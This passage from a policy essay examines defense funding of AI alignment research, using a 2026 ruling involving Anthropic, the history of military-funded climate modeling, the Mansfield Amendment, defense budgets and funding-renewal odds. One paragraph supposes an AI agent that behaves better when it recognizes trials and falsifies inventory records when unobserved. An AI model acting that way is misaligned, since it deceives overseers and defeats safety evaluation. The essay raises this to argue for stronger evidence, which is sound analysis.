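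The most important part of the ruling for alignment concerns training. According to Mondaq, the majority concluded that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. Alignment researchers often try to give a model dispositions that hold when nobody is supervising it. Under this ruling, a defense buyer can treat such a disposition as a security risk if it might interfere with a lawful order. Research on how a model should recognize an unlawful order seems safer, since the January strategy covers only lawful uses.

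A team on a defense contract could also be told to stop using Claude, and would then have to leave a leading model out of its experiments. Researchers who publicly criticize the department have to consider which court was right about retaliation. Anthropic waited almost six months for its victory in California. A university group with a one-year project would have spent almost half of it waiting, probably with less legal help.

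The dispute did not stop the department from paying for related research. DARPA published the AI Forge challenges three months after the designation. Political exposure also exists outside defense contracts. In 2025, a British minister redirected the Alan Turing Institute.

### What researchers will accept

Anthropic's position of selling to the military but refusing certain uses resembled the views AI specialists have expressed in surveys. Aiken, Kagan and Page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 AI professionals for a 2020 report, *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*. Most were positive or neutral about working on projects funded by the Defense Department, and they were more willing if the project had a humanitarian purpose. The 524 machine-learning researchers surveyed for *Ethics and Governance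 of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but were much less opposed to work on military logistics.

Both surveys are now dated, because they came before the government blacklisted an American AI company, and neither was about alignment research. The best recent evidence, the long membership list of the AI Forge forum, is indirect. It shows that universities want the money, but a vice president for research can sign up a university without asking whether its alignment researchers would take part.

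If the old pattern holds, a defense program on supply-depot agents would find willing researchers more easily than one on targeting. The supply-depot program might still change the field through who chooses to apply. Suppose 100 alignment researchers could apply and the 30 with the strongest objections stay away. The other 70 would train the next students and advise on the next call for proposals. The defense-funded part of the field would then become more comfortable with military aims without anyone changing their mind, which is another way Forman's prediction could come true.

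### The charge of borrowed safety language

Some critics think AI researchers also influence the military. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean redefining terms from safety engineering and so helping the military accept systems on weaker evidence than it would demand of other equipment.

The standard comes from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the analysis of technological risk. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose a person to at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure a risk, and the public and its representatives should decide how much of it to tolerate. A safety case then gives the evidence that a particular system stays within that limit.

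Khlaaf and Myers West complain that Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses this order by using a safety case to set the target. An official who sees the term "safety case" may assume that the system has met the usual standard. They also criticize Task Force Lima, a Defense Department group on generative AI, for evaluating models' general capabilities instead of applying established safety procedures. When the task force finished, the department set up a unit for rapid experimentation.

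They are right that the words matter, and the January strategy supports part of their warning, because Hegseth used competition with rivals to justify accepting imperfect alignment. But he lowered the standard openly and on his own authority, without needing an AI company to redefine "safety case". Many alignment researchers would have advised him against lowering it.

The best reply is that traditional methods leave a gap. CNAS (2026) does not name these critics, but it argues that misalignment poses risks beyond ordinary unreliability and can arise in training without an adversary. A safety engineer who measures a failure rate in trials normally assumes that the equipment will behave the same way in service. If an agent fails once in 10,000 trials but once in 100 real tasks because it recognizes the trials, an orthodox safety case would justify approving it on a failure rate that is 100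 times too low. Alignment research that exposes the difference gives officials a reason to demand more evidence.

This reply doesn't excuse vague claims, and Starr's division of labor still holds. Alignment researchers could supply the evidence for one claim in an assurance case, such as that an agent falsifies inventory records no more often when it thinks nobody is checking. Officials who answer to Congress would set the acceptable rate of falsification. A group that needs its contract renewed will be tempted to suggest a rate its method can already meet.

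## How long the money lasts: military support for climate modeling and today's programs

Defense research contracts run for a few years at most before they need renewal, but it could take decades to learn how training gives an AI agent its aims. Climate modeling is the usual example of a science that received early military funding and later flourished. It is a useful precedent, but the military provided a smaller share of the support, and ran its climate program for less time, than the comparison suggests.

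### Forecasts for the armed forces

In 1946 the mathematician John von Neumann, who was working out how to simulate nuclear explosions on the first electronic computers, began to argue that the same machines could predict the weather. Both problems involve fluid flow. Spencer Weart, in his climate history for the American Institute of Physics (AIP), gives two military reasons for interest. Commanders knew that weather could decide a battle, and von Neumann feared that the United States or the Soviet Union might learn to use it as a weapon. The Navy, the Air Force and the civilian Weather Bureau paid for a small group of meteorologists at Princeton, led by Jule Charney.

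In 1950 Charney's team ran its first serious forecast on ENIAC, an Army computer. The team covered North America with a grid of 270 points about 700 kilometers apart. Starting with the real weather on a chosen day, the computer calculated how the air at each point should respond to conditions at neighboring points, advanced the forecast three hours and repeated the calculation. Eight steps made a 24-hour forecast. The team spent so long printing and sorting punched cards that the forecast also took about 24 hours to produce, too long to give any advance warning. It was far from perfect, but it was accurate enough to justify continuing the work.

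The Weather Bureau and the armed forces then created the Joint Numerical Weather Prediction Unit. It opened in Suitland, Maryland, in 1954 and began routine forecasts in May 1955, according to Edwards's *A Brief History of Atmospheric GCMs*. More than a decade passed before computers reliably beat experienced human forecasters. Few defense programs today would support a method for ten years while the older one still worked better. It probably helped that anyone could compare a forecast with the next day's weather and see whether the models were improving.

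Climate modeling grew out of this work. A forecaster predicts tomorrow's weather from today's, while a climate modeler calculates the average weather that follows from fixed conditions such as sunlight and the position of mountains. Both need the same physics, fast computers and observations from high in the atmosphere. Many of those observations came from balloon networks that governments had set up largely for military purposes.

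In 1955 Norman Phillips, a member of the Princeton group, produced the first general circulation model, a simulation of the large-scale pattern of winds. Von Neumann used it to raise government money for a long-term project, which began that year at the Weather Bureau under Joseph Smagorinsky. In 1967 two of Smagorinsky's colleagues, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, published the first estimate of greenhouse warming that experts found plausible, about 2°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Their laboratory eventually became part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The leading American modeling group therefore belonged to a civilian agency from the start, while the armed forces paid for much of the computing and observation that made its work possible.

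### Nile Blue

On March 23, 1971, the Soviet Union set off three underground nuclear explosions about 1,000 miles east of Moscow to test whether the blasts could dig a canal. Soviet planners wanted to redirect north-flowing rivers to irrigate dry land in the south. Stephen Lukasik, the director of ARPA (DARPA's name until 1972), worried that changing the flow into the Arctic Ocean could alter the world's climate. According to Sharon Weinberger, who wrote a history of DARPA, that worry led him to start a classified climate program called Nile Blue.

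ARPA could not judge how the Soviet plan would affect the climate without a model of how the climate behaved on its own, and no good model existed. Rapp, at the defense think tank RAND, wrote in *Climate Modification and National Security* that scientists had only a sketchy idea of what had caused past climate changes and no well-developed way to anticipate future ones.

ARPA hired John Perry, a young Air Force meteorologist, to run the program. One of his first decisions was to end the secrecy, because he thought academic scientists would avoid a classified program during the Vietnam War. But suspicion persisted. That July, The Texas Observer (1972) listed Nile Blue among the code names of secret weather-warfare projects. *Weather Modification and War*, in the activist magazine Science for the People, noted the program's new name, "Climate Dynamics", but still treated it as weapons research.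 A State Department arms-control official with top-secret clearances came to find out what ARPA was hiding and, Perry recalled, was disappointed to find nothing. The suspicion was understandable, since a senator was then asking the Pentagon about reports that American planes were making rain over the Ho Chi Minh trail.

Perry had $3 million to spend, mostly on computer modeling. Some of it saved RAND's climate simulations, which NSF had been about to cancel. RAND used a model that Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa had built at UCLA. According to AIP, RAND published its climate results only in secret reports, so Nile Blue may have been less open than Perry remembered. But some of those reports may date from before Nile Blue, and other modelers did learn RAND's more useful techniques.

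Another $400,000 went to research on past climates. Eric Willis, who ran ARPA's nuclear monitoring, told Perry that nobody could check a climate model without good evidence of past climates. Perry knew nothing about the subject, so he telephoned scientists he had never met and offered them money. He made good use of the freedom ARPA gave its managers, since a review panel would have taken longer and might have objected to a nuclear-monitoring official choosing topics in climate history.

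ARPA also had to justify ILLIAC IV, one of the first supercomputers, whose cost was attracting criticism. Climate modelers were the kind of customers that could help keep the machine running.

Weinberger calls Nile Blue the first US government research on climate change, but this is hard to reconcile with Manabe and Wetherald's work at a government laboratory four years before the Soviet explosions. Her better-supported claim is that the program brought together modelers, meteorologists and specialists in radiation and past climates, who had worked separately. Warren Wiscombe, then an applied mathematician, credits it with turning him into a climate scientist. He had benefited from the program, but redirecting someone's career is a real achievement for a small budget.

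DARPA ended its climate research in 1976, in keeping with its mandate for fixed-term work. The Soviet Union eventually abandoned the river plan. NSF and NOAA took over the research, which by then they wanted for civil reasons. In December 1972, two scientists had warned President Nixon of a coming cooling that could reduce harvests, and Nixon had ordered an interagency panel to study it. The scientists were wrong about the direction of the change, but the panel recommended a government plan for climate research. DARPA often loses knowledge when a manager leaves, but Perry took his to NSF, where he continued the work.

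Nile Blue lasted about five years, only a year longer than the Explainable AI program. Climate modeling survived because other agencies funded it when DARPA stopped.

### The Mansfield Amendment

Sixteen months before the Soviet explosions, Congress had made such research harder to justify. Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969), usually called the Mansfield Amendment, barred the Defense Department from using that year's funds on research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, complained that the department had spent $400 million in a year on research unrelated to its mission. According to Physics Today, officials replied that this was their total for relatively basic research, much of which had current or potential military uses.

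The direct effect was small. The armed services reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434, according to GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship of Research*. Only 220 of those had fiscal year 1970 money, totaling $8.8 million, or about 2 percent of the research funds available that year.

Researchers had more reason to worry about how arbitrary the decisions were. The department gave its reviewers no criteria for what counted as a "direct and apparent" relationship. Army field offices disqualified 28 currently funded projects, and headquarters reinstated half of them. The Navy rejected five of its 200 general physics projects in the first review and 47 in the last. The Air Force dropped 26 nuclear physics projects because it thought they belonged with civil agencies. The Army disqualified a mathematical theory project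 it had funded for 15 years. The Navy disqualified a 14-year project on preventing tooth decay, partly because most sailors did not stay in the Navy long enough to benefit.

ARPA, which interpreted the law more broadly and had fewer levels of review, disqualified no projects, although GAO questioned several of its choices, including $9.6 million for computer tools to help behavioral scientists. A project's survival therefore depended on which defense office funded it. An alignment theorist would have been more likely to lose funding from the Army, which rejected mathematics it could not connect to its own needs.

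The count of canceled projects also understates the harm, because it leaves out proposals that researchers never wrote. The department went further than the law required. It stopped some projects that were using money left over from earlier years, according to Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970). The House Armed Services Committee called the provision "fraught with danger" in April 1970, and the House voted in May to drop it for the following year.

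The permanent rule, added in 1988, is much looser. It requires only that research have, in the defense secretary's opinion, "a potential relationship to a military function or operation," according to Justia's *2016 US Code* (2016). Almost any alignment research could meet that test if the secretary wanted it to. But a secretary can also apply Mansfield's principle without a new law, as the department's planned $1.5 billion shift away from underperforming and non-defense research shows. Even adjusted for inflation, that sum is many times the value of the projects disqualified in 1970.

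The government tried to protect good projects that lost their military funding. It increased NSF's budget request for 1971 so that the foundation could take over some of them. NSF later took over part of Nile Blue as well.

### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

Climate modeling lasted partly because the armed forces needed a closely related product every day, observations were open, modelers could use government computers, and civil agencies were ready to take over.

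Pilots and ship captains needed a forecast every morning, regardless of political priorities in Washington. The Pentagon now uses AI every day too, but its users want answers, and few ask for evidence that the model is trustworthy. They also get less feedback on errors than pilots do. A pilot knows by evening if the morning's forecast was wrong, but an AI agent's false inventory figure might go unnoticed for a year, and a hidden aim might go unnoticed for even longer.

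An assessment of every new model before troops use it would be the closest equivalent to a daily weather forecast. The department wants each new commercial model soon after its release, so demand would be steady if officials insisted on these assessments. Just as climate modelers benefited from better forecasting equations, interpretability researchers could benefit if the assessments examined a model's internal activity, but they would gain little from a checklist of questions and answers.

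Open data is a weaker parallel. Weather crosses borders, so countries need each other's measurements to predict it. The World Weather Watch, founded in the mid-1960s, gave modelers observations from thousands of places. AI researchers have openly available models and the thousands of specimens that TrojAI published, but they usually lack the weights of the most capable models and records of how military systems fail. AI companies that keep their weights secret lose nothing comparable to the foreign data that governments risked losing if they kept their weather data secret.

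Computing is more plentiful now, and AI Forge supplies some to its teams. But alignment researchers have less bargaining power than climate modelers had, because ILLIAC IV's supporters needed climate modelers to help justify the machine, while the data centers of 2026 have plenty of customers.

Yale Mintz's group at UCLA became one of the most influential in climate modeling, even though he sometimes had to scramble for computer time. Its young researchers took the model's code to new jobs, and new groups often started by modifying an older group's program. AI Forge's open-source rule could spread alignment methods in the same way. But good climate code could stay useful for longer than a method for examining one design of AI model, because the physics of the atmosphere doesn't change.

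The United States is least prepared to meet the last condition. NSF is the natural successor because it already leads AI Forge with DARPA, but its own AI research budget is under pressure, and CAISSI's budget is too small to support a field. Britain is better prepared because UK AISI already funds alignment research, although its grants could not support the whole American field if military funding ended.

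Even climate researchers could not fully rely on civilian funding. Weart's *The Discovery of Global Warming* describes budgets that were divided among several agencies, rose for a few years and then stagnated. In the 1980s both the funding and the science came under attack.

### Are the military research offices steadier than DARPA?

A group that dislikes DARPA's deadlines might look to the research offices of the Navy, Air Force and Army, which spend much of their money on basic (6.1) research and have a reputation for patience. One way to test that reputation is to compare the main basic-research budget lines. HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences* lists the Air Force's, and HigherGov has the same series for the Army and DARPA.

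| Basic-research line | 2014 | 2021 | 2024 | Average yearly change, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | $364 million | $304 million | $347 million | 9 percent |
| Army | $217 million | $344 million | $322 million | 9 percent |
| DARPA | $293 million | $449 million | $280 million | 9 percent |

By this measure the two services were no steadier than DARPA. DARPA had the sharpest fall, 38 percent between 2021 and 2024, but the Army's line fell 17 percent in 2024 alone. The Air Force's line varied the least, although it was slightly smaller in 2024 than ten years earlier, even before adjusting for inflation.

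The offices may still be more patient with individual researchers. The best evidence is the projects they gave up in 1970. The Army had funded one mathematics project for 15 years at an average of about $23,000 a year. GAO may have chosen that example because it was extreme, but 72 disqualified Air Force projects show a similar pattern. They cost $3.9 million in 1970 and had already received nearly $19 million, almost five years of support at the 1970 rate. GAO thought many of them would have continued if the law had not changed.

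That evidence is more than fifty years old. If the offices still work this way, they would suit a theorist who needs a modest salary and a few students for a long time, but a group that trains large models would need much more money.

### The 2026 and 2027 budgets

The two latest budget requests proposed cutting basic research, although Congress made the first cut smaller. The 2026 request was $2.266 billion, according to the Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget* (2025). The later figures come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026).

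| Fiscal year | Requested for basic research | Provided |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Not compared here | $2.683 billion |
| 2026 | $2.266 billion | $2.401 billion |
| 2027 | $2.145 billion | Not enacted by early December 2026 |

The 2026 total includes $49.5 million from a separate law. Even excluding that money, Congress appropriated $96 million more than the president had requested in the regular budget. Congress threatened basic research in 1969 but protected it for 2026, so an alignment group cannot assume that either branch will always support it.

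The 2027 request would cut the regular 2026 amount by $207 million. The University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026) breaks this down by service. The Army would lose $129 million, about a quarter of its basic research money, the Navy $71.1 million and the Air Force $20 million. Defense-wide programs, which include DARPA, would gain $13.7 million. If Congress agreed, the whole cut would fall on the three services, whose research offices have the reputation for patience.

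The Army's budget line for basic research in AI and machine learning received $17.0 million in 2026 and has no figure for 2027. Its lines for applied AI research and advanced AI technology are also blank, so the Army may have moved the work elsewhere rather than ended it. The budget tables give no reason, so a research group would have to ask an official which happened. In the same tables, the test director's account falls from $336 million to $112 million.

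Congress had not settled any of this by December. The House Appropriations Committee approved its defense bill 34 to 27, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. By late November the House had passed only three of the twelve 2027 spending bills and the Senate none, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). A stopgap law kept most spending near 2026 levels until December 11. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported on December 3 that the White House was preparing for another stopgap until March 31.

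A stopgap helps existing teams if it postpones a cut, but it usually prevents agencies from starting new programs. This problem is becoming more common. Fiscal year 2025 was the first that the military spent entirely under a stopgap, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. A university that hoped to begin an alignment project that year might have had to wait even if a program manager was willing to support it.

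### Four renewals

An alignment group that wanted to work on one problem for 20 years could do so through five consecutive programs as long as Explainable AI. It would need four renewals. If each had a 70 percent chance of success and the outcomes were independent, the chance of an unbroken line would be

0.7⁴ = 0.24.

The group would have a three-in-four chance of losing its funding at some point, even though it was likely to win any one renewal. Shorter programs make the problem worse.

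| Length of each program | Example | Renewals needed in 20 years | Chance of no break, at 70 percent each | Renewal chance needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Nile Blue | 3 | 34 percent | 79 percent |
| 4 years | Explainable AI | 4 | 24 percent | 84 percent |
| 3 years | AIQ | 6 | 12 percent | 89 percent |
| 2 years | CLARA | 9 | 4 percent | 93 percent |
| 1 year | AI Forge | 19 | 0.1 percent | 96 percent |

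The 70 percent figure is only an illustration. A funder that decides every year may renew more readily than one that decides every four years, because it commits less money each time. But AI Forge would have to renew a team 96 percent of the time for the team to have a 50 percent chance of lasting 20 years, even as the program's list of challenges kept changing. A new competition may also be harder to win than a renewal, especially when the subject changes, as it did between Assured Autonomy and AIQ.

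A second patron improves the odds considerably. Suppose two funders decide independently, each with a 70 percent chance of saying yes, and either could support the whole group. Both refuse only 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so the group survives each renewal with a probability of 91 percent. Over four renewals, that gives

0.91⁴ = 0.69.

ARPA (later DARPA) began funding RAND's climate modelers when NSF was about to drop them. When DARPA stopped funding climate modeling, NSF and NOAA took over support for the wider field.

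The improvement depends heavily on the patrons deciding independently. Suppose a political or budget crisis makes both refuse at one renewal in five. At other renewals, each independently says yes with a probability of 87.5 percent, so each patron's overall chance of renewing is still 70 percent. The group then survives a renewal 79 percent of the time, and its chance of lasting through all four renewals falls from 69 to 38 percent.

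DARPA and NSF look more like this second pair. They answer to the same president and depend on the same Congress, and the 2026 request cut AI research at both by about a quarter. An American alignment group with DARPA money would therefore gain more security by adding a private donor or, where the rules allow, a British grant than by adding NSF money. Private donors also change their minds, but usually for different reasons. The researchers who edited facts in GPT models had both a DARPA contract and a philanthropic alignment grant. This combination protects a group only if the donor can pay for all the work when the contract ends, and a donor who had planned to cover a tenth of the cost may not be able to.
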